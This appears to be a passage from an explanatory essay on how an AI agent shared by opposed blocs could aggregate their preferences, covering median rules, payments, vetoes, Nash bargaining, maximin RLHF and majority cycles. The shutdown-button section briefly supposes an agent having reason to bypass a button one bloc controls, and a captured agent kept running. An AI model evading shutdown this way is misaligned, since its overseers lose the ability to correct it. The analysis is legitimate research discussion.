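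Exaggerating can't help a voter when the outcome is the median of the reported positions. A voter north of the median who claims to be even further north leaves it unchanged, and one who claims to be south of it can only move it south, away from where they want it.

With two blocs, a single phantom can be enough. If the designer puts it at 0.25 and the blocs' ideals are 0.5 and 0, the median is 0.25, so the vessel patrols where averaging honest reports would have sent it. But the blocs have hardly influenced the result, because the vessel goes to the phantom's position whenever their ideals are on opposite sides of it. Choosing that position is as contentious as choosing the patrol.

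A median of the principals' own ideals, without phantoms, gives the larger bloc everything. The following table uses the original scale and 100 principals.

| Rule | A has 51 | A has 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Average, everyone honest | 0.255 | 0.245 |
| Average, everyone strategic | 0.02 | 0 |
| Median without phantoms | 0.5 | 0 |
| Median with 101 evenly spaced phantoms | 0.02 | 0 |

If two principals move from A to B, the ordinary median jumps from A's ideal to B's. Evenly spaced phantoms prevent this jump without anyone having to lie. The phantoms favour B here only because B's ideal is at the centre of the scale. Renault and Trannoy found that, even though people exaggerate, averaging can protect a minority better than majority voting if the minority is large enough or the majority's choice is bad enough for it.

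Kleine Buening and colleagues built a median into RLHF. Their method first estimates how much each labeller values each feature from that labeller's comparisons. It then takes the median value for each feature, allows for uncertainty in the estimates, and picks the policy with the best worst-case score. If the reported values were known exactly, nobody could gain by lying. In practice, estimation errors can make a slightly liked feature look disliked, which leaves a small incentive to lie. The upper limit on this incentive shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per labeller, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

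This method relies on assumptions that opposed blocs are likely to violate. The features must be known, and each person's reward must be a weighted sum of them. The comparisons must cover the whole range of policies, since a lie could lead the agent to any of them. The agent must also be able to set each feature independently. If the features are hours spent beside A's convoy and hours spent beside B's, the guarantee doesn't apply, because a vessel can't spend all its hours beside both.

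The claim that the method approaches the best total welfare requires the median to be close to the average. Kleine Buening and colleagues derive this by treating labellers as independent draws from one distribution, but a population split into blocs can have a median far from its average however many people the designer asks. Suppose the only feature is whether the vessel favours A. If 51 labellers value this at 0.1 and 49 value it at −1, the average is about −0.44, and an agent that maximised the total would favour B. The median is 0.1, so even if every labeller reports honestly, the median agent favours A on every voyage, putting the weak preference of 51 people ahead of the strong preference of 49.

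### Demonstrations with real consequences

When people earn enough of their reward through their own demonstrations, they lose much of it by misleading the agent. Fickinger and colleagues call this arrangement collegial. For example, an officer who teaches the agent by escorting a real convoy suffers real losses if the demonstration is misleading.

Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters taught it to make racist comments. They argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such comments would have had consequences for the people who made them.

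In the model, each human maximises

β × (reward from their own demonstration) + (expected reward from the robot's behaviour)

Suppose rewards are whole numbers no greater than M. A human who gives a dishonest demonstration loses at least 1 unit of direct reward, which is weighted by β, and can gain at most M from the robot. If β > M, honesty is best under any procedure. With M = 10, this condition requires people to care more than ten times as much about the demonstration as about the robot's later behaviour. The paper defines M as the limit for a single step, but for longer journeys the argument needs the limit for the whole journey. With 40 steps worth up to 10 each, β would have to exceed 400.

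If rewards aren't whole numbers, the condition becomes β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between a person's best option and any worse one. For the vessel, M is 1 and γ is 1 − *c*.

| Value of *c* | β must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |

The guarantee is hardest to meet when the compromise is good, because a bloc then loses little by demonstrating its second choice. In the grid test, the strategic human became honest only when β exceeded about 100, and total welfare then rose significantly.

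Smaller consequences can still prevent some lies. Fickinger and colleagues consider a vote among three people on three options, where the most popular option wins and ties are broken at random. Each person's utilities add up to 1. Suppose the other two voters back your second and third choices. An honest vote creates a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, so you do better by voting for your second choice if it is worth more than 1/3. This holds for one-third of all possible utilities. If you also receive the option you vote for, with β = 1, lying is better only when twice the value of your second choice exceeds the value of your first choice plus 1/3, which holds for one-ninth of possible utilities. Someone with utilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 would lie in the first case but not in the second.

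The first paper by Fickinger and colleagues gives a bound for a robot that people operate by remote control. Each person controls it for T rounds. The robot takes each person's most frequent action as their vote, and then carries out the most popular action once. To change their vote, a person must spend at least half of their rounds on something other than their favourite. If utilities are below C, and the favourite beats everything else by more than ε, the lie costs more than Tε/2 and gains less than C. Honesty is therefore best if

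T > 2C/ε

At *c* = 0.6, C is about 1 and ε about 0.4, so six voyages under each bloc's command are enough. At *c* = 0.9, each bloc needs 21.

However, the robot in this model acts alone only once. If the agent were going to run 100 voyages, a bloc could gain 100 times as much by lying, and each bloc would first need to command about 500 voyages at *c* = 0.6. The blocs would have sailed the vessel themselves 1,000 times to train an agent for 100 voyages, and the agent would still have learned only their favourite missions.

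### Charging for influence

Economists often use payments to prevent lying. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) scheme, each participant pays for the loss that its presence causes the others. At *c* = 0.6, an agent that served only B would escort B's convoy, worth 1 to B. With A involved, the agent runs the joint patrol, worth 0.6 to B, so A pays 0.4. B pays 0.4 for the same reason, and each bloc is left with 0.2. If A called the joint patrol worthless and won its own escort, it would pay 1 and be left with nothing.

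Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, adapted this scheme to language models that several groups train together. They proved that when a developer maximises the groups' total reward without charging them, a group can usually gain by misreporting its preferences, for instance by understating how much it likes its least favourite answer. Groups can also gain by overstating their size. With the right payments, a group does best by reporting both its preferences and its size honestly, and honesty remains nearly the best strategy when the reports contain small errors.

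Sun and colleagues have in mind departments of one company, or hospitals in one city, which share core values but differ in focus. They assume a group's utility is the value it gets from the model minus the money it pays. States may not accept putting a price on a convoy's safety, and a richer state could bid more. The scheme also needs someone outside the two blocs to keep the money, because if B received A's payments, B would have a reason to inflate them.

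### When a bloc wants to deny its enemy help

All these remedies become weaker if a bloc gains from the other's losses. Suppose, as before, that each bloc's utility is its own benefit minus λ times the other's. A lie that turns an escort for A into an escort for B then raises B's utility by 1 + λ, because B gains an escort and A loses one.

The loss from lying may not rise with it. If B trains the agent by sailing its own ships, a misleading voyage reduces B's protection and doesn't affect A. Suppose this loss is 0.4 per misleading voyage and the agent uses the remote-control rule, so B must fake half of its voyages. B is then certain to stay honest only if it sails more than 5 × (1 + λ) training voyages for each voyage the agent will run.

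| Hostility (λ) | B's own voyages needed per agent voyage |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 5 |
| 1 | More than 10 |
| 3 | More than 20 |
| 9 | More than 50 |

Lying can still do a principal enough harm to deter it. A navy that escorts 200 convoys a year itself and leaves ten to the agent has a ratio of 20. It would stay honest unless it valued a loss to its enemy more than three times as highly as an equal gain for itself. But the ratio falls as the agent takes over more of the work. If the navy and the agent each ran 100 voyages, the bound wouldn't guarantee honesty even between blocs with no hostility at all. The less the agent does, the better the consequences of lying protect against it. They would also lead a spiteful bloc to reveal its spite, and the agent would then have to decide whether to count it.

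The median fails for another reason, which is that Moulin's theorem doesn't apply to preferences with two peaks. Suppose B only wants to keep the vessel far from A's ideal of 0.5. B's preferences then peak at both ends of the scale. If the phantom is at 0.75 and B honestly reports its favourite position, −1, the vessel goes to 0.5, the worst place for B. If B falsely reports 1, the vessel goes to 0.75, which B prefers.

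Payments give a hostile bloc a new way to hurt its rival. In the example above, B can claim that its own escort is worth 1.19 rather than 1. The joint patrol still wins, with a total of 1.2, and B still pays 0.4, but A's payment rises from 0.4 to 0.59. Because the lie costs B nothing, B has a reason to tell it if it takes even slight pleasure in A paying more.

Only the procedures that Gibbard found unattractive give a bloc no reason to misreport its preferences, however hostile it is to the other bloc's missions. Under a random ballot, for example, B can do no better than name its favourite, even if it is spiteful. The blocs would need to remove sabotage from the list of missions first, because whatever the winning ballot names is carried out.

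### Honest answers from a chosen panel

Even if nobody lies, whoever decides which people answer which questions can steer the agent. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives an example with two honest people who can each judge one chatbot answer. Alice is the more likely of the two to call a health answer unsafe, and Bob is the more likely to call a political answer unsafe. If Alice judges the health answer and Bob the political one, the model learns from more "unsafe" verdicts, on average, than if they swap.

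Liu and colleagues tested this on existing datasets. A simulated organiser chose whom to ask about each item using people's past judgements, without seeing their current ones. It kept everyone's workload and the number of judgements per item fixed. In one dataset, 48 people had rated road hazards in video clips. Steering the ratings upwards raised the share of clips that the trained model flagged as highly hazardous by about 12 percentage points, and steering them downwards lowered it by about 9, compared with models trained on assignments that ignored past judgements.

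The results for chatbot safety varied more. On one split of the data, the share of answers the model flagged as unsafe rose from 16% to 72%, and on another it rose from 0% to 5%. In the largest design, the direction of the estimated effect depended on which ordinary assignments the researchers used for comparison.

On a shared vessel, requiring the same number of officers from each bloc on every question stops an organiser from sending A's officers to the questions that matter most, but the organiser can still choose the most accommodating members of one bloc for each question. In the chatbot tests, the organiser could shift the model even while keeping the demographic make-up of every panel fixed. On the video data, Liu and colleagues narrowed the gap between the upward and downward models by fixing some assignments in advance with a rule that ignored past judgements. Two blocs that distrust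 the organiser could draw all the assignments by lot.

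## Vetoes, bargaining and taking turns

Even if both blocs report their goals honestly, each may fear that the other will overrule it. They could agree on a rule that guarantees each of them something, whatever the other wants.

### A veto for each bloc

The simplest guarantee is a veto. Suppose the vessel can also stay in port, which is worth 0 to both blocs, and sails only on missions that neither bloc vetoes. If each bloc vetoes the other's escort, the joint patrol is the only mission left. It beats staying in port whenever *c* is above zero, so a veto can produce a compromise.

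But A can also veto the joint patrol, hoping that B will give in and allow A's escort. If B does the same, the vessel stays in port. Neither bloc can then gain by relenting alone, because the other would still allow only its own escort, which is worth nothing to the bloc that relents. At *c* = 0.6, each bloc gets 0 from this stalemate instead of the 0.6 it could have had.

Sometimes no mission can help both blocs. Suppose each bloc resents the other's gains as much as it values its own (the earlier case of λ = 1). A's escort is worth 1 to A and −1 to B, and the joint patrol is worth 0 to both. Any mission or lottery that is better than port for one bloc is worse for the other, which will veto it.

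Stalemate doesn't hurt everyone equally. Suppose that A's own ships give it 0.7 per voyage when the vessel stays in port, while B has no ships. At *c* = 0.6, A will veto the joint patrol. B's best hope is to offer A something worth at least 0.7, such as A's escort on one voyage in four and a joint patrol on the other three. That deal would give B 0.45 per voyage. Both can veto, but A's veto is worth more because A still gets 0.7 per voyage without a deal.

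Strong objection rights can block proposals that meet the basic requirements. In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) had six language-model modules judge six designs for keeping a computer network in agreement when some machines fail. All six designs met the basic requirements. Under a rule that made some objections binding no matter how much support a design had, the modules accepted two designs. After one revision of the rule, they accepted three. The modules accepted more designs under rules that gave objectors less power. The test covered six designs in a single run, so it is only an illustration.

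A narrower veto may cause fewer stalemates. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes stakeholders who approve an AI system only if it meets their minimum requirements, with a separate approval for each use. For instance, B might approve any patrol that stays out of its harbours and lose the right to object to anything else. The blocs would still have to agree on which requirements are reasonable, since A could require the vessel to escort A's convoy.

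### Who may shut the agent down

If each bloc has a button that sends the vessel back to port, each can veto any mission, including one already under way. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) considers this arrangement for AI systems with several overseers, along with the opposite one, in which all of them must agree to a shutdown. It also suggests building shared control into the system, such as by requiring a password from each owner before it will run or by dividing its components among them.

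The choice greatly affects how often the agent stops. Suppose each owner independently has a 10% chance of wanting to stop any given voyage. With two owners, the vessel stops 19% of the time if either can stop it, and 1% of the time if both must agree. With ten owners, it stops 65% of the time if any one can stop it, and almost never if all must agree. *ARCHES* warns that owners who disagree about whether a system is working properly may shut it down so often that it isn't worth sharing.

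Requiring agreement for a shutdown has a worse flaw when the principals are opposed. If a fault makes the agent escort only A's convoys, A has no reason to agree to shut it down. A bloc that has captured the agent can therefore keep it running.

Individual buttons invite threats instead. During an escort for A, B loses nothing by pressing its button, so it can demand something in return for not pressing it. During a joint patrol, B would lose *c* by pressing it, so the threat is less believable. *ARCHES* recommends giving such power only to secure and trustworthy institutions, and being able to withdraw it if they abuse it. But two states would probably accuse each other of abuse. *ARCHES* also argues against building systems that would cause widespread harm if they stopped without warning. A safer button might let the vessel finish its current escort before returning to port.

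The agent must also obey its shutdown button. As the example of A's officer showed, an agent that maximises the sum of utilities can have reason to bypass a button that only one bloc controls. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which accepts correction from legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions. It describes an unsolved problem: how to build an agent that defers to legitimate authority but still refuses misuse. Opposed blocs would need to agree on what "legitimate" means before their first dispute.

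### Acting only where wishes agree

A less rigid rule would let the agent act where its principals' wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed something like this for a superintelligent machine serving all of humanity. The machine would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together, and it would act where those predicted wishes agreed.

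Coherence requires strong agreement among many people without strong disagreement from others, not just a majority vote. Yudkowsky suggests that a firm preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and confused preference held by 60%. Blocking an action should require less agreement than taking one, especially when the machine has extrapolated far from what people want now.

Where humanity's future choices are unpredictable, the machine should leave options open. If the predictions become too uncertain or contradictory, it should leave the question pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

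Extrapolation would help with the vessel if the blocs disagreed only about the facts. If A wants to patrol the north and B the south because they disagree about where the raiders are, better information would lead them to want the same patrol. But if each bloc wants its own convoy protected, knowing more won't change that. The agent could still avoid whatever both blocs oppose, and run a joint patrol if both would endorse one. Otherwise, it would wait, which favors whichever bloc needs the vessel less.

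The LessWrong Wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values won't converge among the proposal's main problems. Yudkowsky never promised that they would, and wanted any failure to be visible and safe. While still writing the essay, Yudkowsky also began to doubt the rules on agreement, because they might make it too hard to improve the machine's original design. Yudkowsky came to think that a sufficiently strong win might need to rewrite the whole process without a compromise.

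The essay also describes how enemies might accept the same procedure. Terrorist programmers who were cautious enough to doubt their own wisdom might agree to extrapolate everyone's wishes, expecting the whole world to adopt their religion. Yudkowsky would agree too, but without expecting that outcome. This resembles Mongin's spurious unanimity, since each side accepts the procedure because it expects to be proved right. The agreement might still prevent a fight over who programs the machine, but the losing side would have good reason to stop the machine after seeing the result.

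### Dividing the gains from a deal

Instead of waiting for wishes to converge, the agent could choose the deal that two rational blocs would strike. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, treated the outcome without a deal as the starting point and asked how two equally skilled bargainers would divide the gains. The mathematician's answer follows from four conditions:

- The result doesn't depend on the units in which each party measures utility.
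- No other available deal is better for both parties.
- If the situation is symmetrical, both parties get the same.
- If the parties would choose a certain deal from a long list, they would also choose it from a shorter list that still contains it.

Only one rule meets all four. It chooses the deal that maximises the product of the two gains:

(U_A − d_A) × (U_B − d_B)

The disagreement point, (d_A, d_B), is what each bloc gets without a deal. The blocs may use lotteries, and neither accepts less than its disagreement value.

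Nash's proof rescales the utilities so that the deal with the highest product gives each party a gain of 1. No available deal can then give a total gain above 2, because if one did, some lottery between it and the first deal would have a higher product. The proof next adds imaginary deals until the list is symmetrical, keeping every total at or below 2. By symmetry, the parties would choose a gain of 1 each, and removing the imaginary deals doesn't change that choice.

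Suppose staying in port is worth 0 to both blocs. At *c* = 0.6, the product of the joint patrol's values to the two blocs is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. No lottery gives a higher product, so the agent always chooses the joint patrol. At *c* = 0.4, the joint patrol's product is 0.16, while a coin toss between the two escorts gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the agent tosses the coin.

This rule avoids the problem that weighted sums have with units. If B doubles all its numbers, every product doubles and the agent makes the same choice. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings, and the solution gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. That doesn't mean Bill did better, because the two scales can't be compared.

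It can still favour one party. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) considers two parties dividing a pie. One party's utility is proportional to its share. The other's is the square root of its share, which makes it more reluctant to gamble. Nash's rule gives this cautious party only a third of the pie. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain, raises this to about 38%. A bloc that dreads losing a convoy may therefore get less of the vessel.

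### How threats pay

The result also depends on what happens if there is no deal. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that designers usually leave this implicit. Suppose again that A has ships of its own and B has none. The table shows the utilities that Nash's rule gives A and B.

| What A gets without a deal | *c* = 0.6: A, B | *c* = 0.4: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.50 |
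| 0.2 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.75, 0.38 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.90, 0.15 | 0.90, 0.10 |

A small advantage doesn't change the mission at *c* = 0.6, just as rough weights are enough when the compromise is good. At *c* = 0.4, every improvement in A's position comes partly at B's expense.

Some of this is reasonable, since A would have little reason to share a vessel that served it worse than its own ships. But a bloc can also move the disagreement point by making the other bloc's position worse. Nash's 1950 paper excluded this by assuming that neither party could affect the other without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cover threats.

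Suppose that A threatens to blockade B's port if there is no deal. The blockade would lower B's utility by 0.5 and A's by 0.1. At *c* = 0.4, Nash's rule then gives A's escort 70% of the voyages instead of 50%, so A gains 0.2 per voyage without carrying out the threat. At *c* = 0.6, the same threat raises A's utility by less than 0.02. When a joint patrol is no better than a coin toss, a bloc gains from making a threat whenever carrying it out would hurt the other bloc more. B then has a reason to prepare a threat of its own, so the shared agent would give both blocs a motive to arm.

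The blocs could write the disagreement point into their treaty, for example by counting each bloc's own ships but not blockades or anything else a bloc would do only to hurt its partner. An agent that ignored outside options altogether would remove the reward for threats, but it might also drive a bloc away. Bloc A won't stay for a joint patrol worth 0.6 if its own ships are worth 0.8.

Delay can have a similar effect. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains that when two parties take turns making offers, the more patient one has more bargaining power. A bloc with convoys waiting in harbour is unlikely to be the more patient one, so it would probably have less power. As both parties become very patient, the split approaches the Nash bargaining solution.

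### Helping whoever is worst off

An agent could ignore bargaining strength and maximise the utility of whichever bloc is worse off. This rule, called maximin, also chooses the joint patrol at *c* = 0.6 and, if lotteries are available, the coin toss at *c* = 0.4. Unlike Nash's rule, it requires measuring the blocs' utilities in a common unit.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, built maximin into language model training. Their method starts with a separate reward model for each group. It assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits the reward models, and repeats these two steps until the groups stabilise. It then trains the language model. At each step, it finds the group the current model serves worst and adjusts the model in that group's favour, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original.

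In a test with the small language model GPT-2, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long, while the maximin method produced reviews that were both positive and short.

The researchers then used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the users and judging the answers. For one pair of groups, the table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

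| Training method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| Single reward, first group ten times larger | 55.1 | 45.1 |

Maximin helped the smaller group without hurting the larger one. It even beat the single reward for both groups when they were equal in size, so the groups' wishes were evidently compatible to some extent. For example, a review can be both positive and short. These tests show that maximin can find a compromise that ordinary training misses, but they provide little evidence about strict opposition, such as when two convoys each want all of a vessel's time.

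Maximin works badly when one bloc is very hard to satisfy. Suppose B's convoy is so slow that even a full escort is worth only 0.1 to B, and a joint patrol is worth 0.05. A's utilities haven't changed, so the joint patrol still gives A 0.6. A maximin agent that can use lotteries will escort B on about 85% of voyages and run joint patrols on the rest. Compared with always running joint patrols, this raises B's expected utility from 0.05 to about 0.09 and cuts A's from 0.6 to about 0.09. Nash's rule still selects the joint patrol, because rescaling B's utilities doesn't change its choice. If nothing the vessel did could help B at all, maximin would score every mission 0, and the agent would have no reason to help A either.

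### Coins and rotas

Even strictly opposed blocs can agree to choose between the two escorts by coin toss, and Nash recognised that a fair bargain might be an agreement to let chance decide who gains. Alternating the escorts gives each bloc the same average of 0.5 without relying on chance. Over ten voyages, there is about an 11% chance that coin tosses give one bloc or the other its preferred escort at least eight times, while alternating gives each bloc its preferred escort exactly five times.

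An agent that follows Nash's rule or maximin must treat the coin's result as binding. If it recalculates after the coin lands in A's favour, A's escort scores 0 under either rule because it gives B nothing. Another toss scores well, so the agent would keep tossing the coin and never leave port.

With a rota, the bloc that goes first has an advantage if the arrangement might end early. If there is a 20% chance that it ends after each voyage, that bloc can expect about 56% of the escorts. The blocs could toss a coin for the first turn.

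Shutdown buttons also complicate a rota. Once A has had its escort, it can stop B's without losing anything on that voyage. A's main reason not to is that B could stop A's next escort in return. This reason disappears when A expects no more turns, so as the treaty nears its end, the blocs may need to suspend individual buttons except for genuine faults.

Taking turns, like the random ballot, is a poor choice when a good compromise exists, because each bloc will use its turn to choose its own escort. At *c* = 0.6, the agent should therefore offer the blocs a joint patrol on every voyage before it starts a rota.

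### Sharing in proportion to numbers

When the blocs differ in size, a lottery can give each a chance of winning proportional to its size. The random ballot of the previous section, also called random dictatorship, does this exactly. If two principals in every hundred switch sides, the chances change by two percentage points, so there is no sudden flip at 51%.

Kim and colleagues wanted something similar for agents that learn from pooled comparisons. Random dictatorship isn't possible there, because such data don't fully reveal each group's size, so they looked for a method with four properties:

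- Moving an option up somebody's ranking never makes the agent less likely to choose it.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the agent favours it.
- The agent chooses each option with a probability of at least α times the share of people who rank it first, where α is above zero and at most 1.
- A group that lies can't raise its favourite's probability above a limit that depends on the group's size.

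Their method finds each option's lowest win rate against any rival, *u*. No more than that share of people can rank the option first, because anyone who did would choose it over every rival. The agent then picks each option with probability

π(option) = *u*(option) / (sum of *u* over all options)

Suppose A has 51% of the vessel's principals. The lowest win rate is 0.51 for A's escort and 0.49 for both the other escort and the joint patrol. The agent runs missions in proportion to these rates, so A's escort gets 34% of voyages and the other two get 33% each. Nobody ranks the joint patrol first, but the comparisons don't rule out that 49% of people do. If the two escorts were the only options, they would split the voyages 51% to 49%.

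Near-copies affect this method less than they affect the Borda rule, but they can still distort the result. If everyone ranks a second version of B's escort just below the original, the copy's lowest win rate is zero and nothing changes. But if people choose between the two versions at random, each gets a *u* of 0.49. B's escorts then together get 49% of voyages, and A's share falls to 26%.

Kim and colleagues proved that a group with a share *w* of the population cannot raise its favourite's probability above (1 + *w*)/2 by lying. In the example with three missions, A's limit is lower, at 51%, and A can reach it by ranking the joint patrol last. The vessel then never runs the joint patrol, so A gains from lying only when *c* is below about 0.51. At *c* = 0.4, the lie makes B better off too.

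The researchers tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The win rate measures how often people preferred the method's choice to a film picked at random.

| Method | Win rate | α |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 78% | 0 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 77% | 0 |
| Proportional method | 60% | 0.49 |

Serving everyone's favourites in proportion meant more often recommending films that most people liked less. The method has a setting that moves it gradually towards the majority's choice, and at its extreme the results matched RLHF's, with a win rate of 78% and an α of 0. Kim and colleagues proved that no method can both guarantee every group a share and always choose an option that would beat each of the others in a majority vote.

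Results for a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, were more mixed. When 1,000 simulated people had different favourites among ten colours, α was only 0.09, although direct preference optimisation scored almost zero. On a dataset of ordinary instructions, α was 0.50 against 0.38 when the groups differed over style, and 0.14 against 0.13 when they differed over level of expertise. The method seems better suited to choosing from a short list of missions than to writing text, where it is hard to measure which group an answer serves.

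### When turns fail

Lotteries and rotas share out a series of similar decisions fairly, but they are much less useful for a decision that the blocs can't reverse. If A wants to block a strait permanently by sinking old ships in it, and B wants to keep it open, the vessel can't block it on alternate days. A coin toss would give each bloc an equal chance, but the loser would have less reason to accept the result because there would be no later turn. The blocs could require unanimity for irreversible actions and take turns on everything else, but B would then win the dispute over the strait by default.

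Turns may also be worth different amounts. Suppose that both blocs value an escort at 5 in winter, when raiders are active, and at 1 in summer. If A gets every winter voyage and B every summer one, each has half the voyages, but A averages 2.5 across all voyages and B only 0.5. Alternating within each season gives both an average of 1.5. If B instead values an escort at 1 in winter and 5 in summer, both do better when A gets the winters and B the summers, averaging 2.5 each.

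If the agent asked which voyages mattered most, each bloc would have a reason to call all of its voyages urgent. Each bloc could instead receive a fixed number of priority claims a year. A bloc that used a claim on a quiet voyage would have one fewer for a dangerous one.

Finally, one bloc may use its turn to undo what the other has done. If A has the vessel lay marker buoys and B has it remove them, two voyages leave the buoys as they were and neither convoy escorted. If laying the buoys takes two voyages, A never finishes. Longer turns would let A finish, but B would wait longer and have more reason to walk out. The treaty could forbid each bloc from reversing the other's work, but then whichever bloc went first would decide the matter permanently.

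## Three or more blocs and majority cycles

When two blocs vote on the vessel's missions, the larger one wins every vote. With three blocs that each have less than half the votes, any two can outvote the third, and the winning pair can change from one vote to the next.

Suppose a third bloc, C, joins as an equal partner, and the three must choose a home port for the vessel. Each bloc wants the vessel to be able to reach its own port quickly. A strong current runs in a ring from C's port to B's, from B's to A's, and from A's back to C's, so the vessel can reach A's port quickly from B's but only slowly from C's.

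| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A's port | B's port | C's port |
| B | B's port | C's port | A's port |
| C | C's port | A's port | B's port |

A's port beats B's by two to one, because A and C both prefer it. B's port beats C's, and C's beats A's, by the same margin. Whichever port the agent picks, two-thirds of the principals would prefer one specific alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. An option that beats every other in a majority vote is now called a Condorcet winner, and none of these ports is one.

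With these rankings, blocs of unequal size can also produce a cycle, for example with shares of 49%, 26% and 25%. If one bloc has more than half the principals, there is no cycle, because that bloc's ranking becomes the majority's.

No reward model can represent a majority cycle, because A's port would have to score higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without ties, a single score can match every majority preference if and only if there is no cycle. In a simulation with three options, about 6% of the possible mixes of rankings produced a cycle. If people's rankings are random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of options grows.

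Real rankings aren't random, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much rarer. If the three ports lay along a straight coast and each bloc preferred nearer ones, the middle port would beat both others. But a language model can write a huge number of answers to one question, which gives cycles many chances to occur.

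### Arrow's theorem

Other ways of combining rankings have problems too. Arrow's theorem covers any procedure that turns the rankings of two or more voters into one collective ranking. If there are at least three options, no procedure meets all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** it accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- **Ordering:** it always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
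- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective ranking of two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail.

Each practical rule therefore gives up at least one condition.

| Rule | What it gives up |
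|---|---|
| Majority votes between pairs of options | Ordering |
| The Borda rule, which standard reward learning follows | Independence |
| Counting first choices only | Independence and weak Pareto |
| Treating options as tied unless every bloc agrees | Ordering |
| Majority votes on options along a line, with single-peaked preferences | Unrestricted domain |
| A ranking fixed in the treaty | Weak Pareto |
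| Following one bloc | Non-dictatorship |

If two blocs of unequal size each vote as a unit, majority voting also makes the larger bloc a dictator in Arrow's sense.

The fourth rule breaks the ordering condition because two options can each tie with a third without tying with each other. The agent may have to treat A's escort as tied with each of two joint patrols, although everyone prefers one patrol to the other. Gibbard showed that allowing such ties while keeping Arrow's other conditions always gives each member of some group of voters a veto, which brings back the risk of stalemate.

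A weighted sum of utilities avoids the theorem by using more than rankings. If each bloc values its first choice at 1, its second at 0.5 and its third at 0, the three ports tie at 1.5. But the agent then needs a common unit for the blocs' utilities.

### Coalitions that never settle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Arrow's own view that a rule for dividing a pie among selfish people needn't work for people who want smaller slices. This relaxes the first condition, but majority voting still fails. Suppose the three blocs divide 100 hours of the vessel's time, and each cares only about its own hours.

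| Hours for A, B and C | Loses to | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 0 | 60, 0, 40 | A and C |
| 60, 0, 40 | 0, 50, 50 | B and C |
| 0, 50, 50 | 40, 0, 60 | A and C |
| 40, 0, 60 | 50, 50, 0 | A and B |

The fourth vote brings the blocs back to where they started. A majority can overturn any division, even an equal one, because someone can always propose splitting one bloc's hours between the other two, who will both vote for the change. For example, an equal split loses to 50, 50, 0.

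If three blocs vote every month, the agent may adopt a new schedule every month, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Two equal blocs will instead keep whatever division of hours they start with, because any change that gives one bloc more hours gives the other fewer and so cannot win a majority.

### Whoever sets the order of votes

Someone has to decide when the voting stops and which options come up first. Suppose the blocs vote on two ports and then compare the winner with the third. If they start with B's port against C's, B's wins and then loses to A's. If they start with C's against A's, B's port wins in the end, and if they start with A's against B's, C's does. The port left until last always wins, so the person who sets the order chooses the port.

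Voters who know the order of the votes can look ahead. If A's port comes last, bloc B can foresee that its own port would lose the final vote to A's, which B likes least. B does better by voting for C's port in the first round, because C's port will then beat A's. But an organiser who expects this can still get A's port chosen by putting B's last instead.

The organiser has much more control over the outcome when options differ in at least two ways, such as how far north and how far east the vessel patrols. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that if each voter prefers options closer to an ideal point, then in almost all cases every option loses a majority vote to some other option. A series of majority votes can then lead from any option to any other. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities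 in Formal Voting Models*, extended this to much more general preferences and noted that the votes can lead to options that everyone likes less than the starting point.

For example, an organiser could start with a nearly equal division of the vessel's hours and propose three changes.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 34 | 33 | 33 | 100 |
| After vote 1 | 0 | 34 | 34 | 68 |
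| After vote 2 | 1 | 0 | 35 | 36 |
| After vote 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Each change passes by two to one because two blocs gain an hour. At the end, all three blocs are worse off than at the start, and their incoherence has let the organiser take control of the vessel, with 97 hours to use as it likes.

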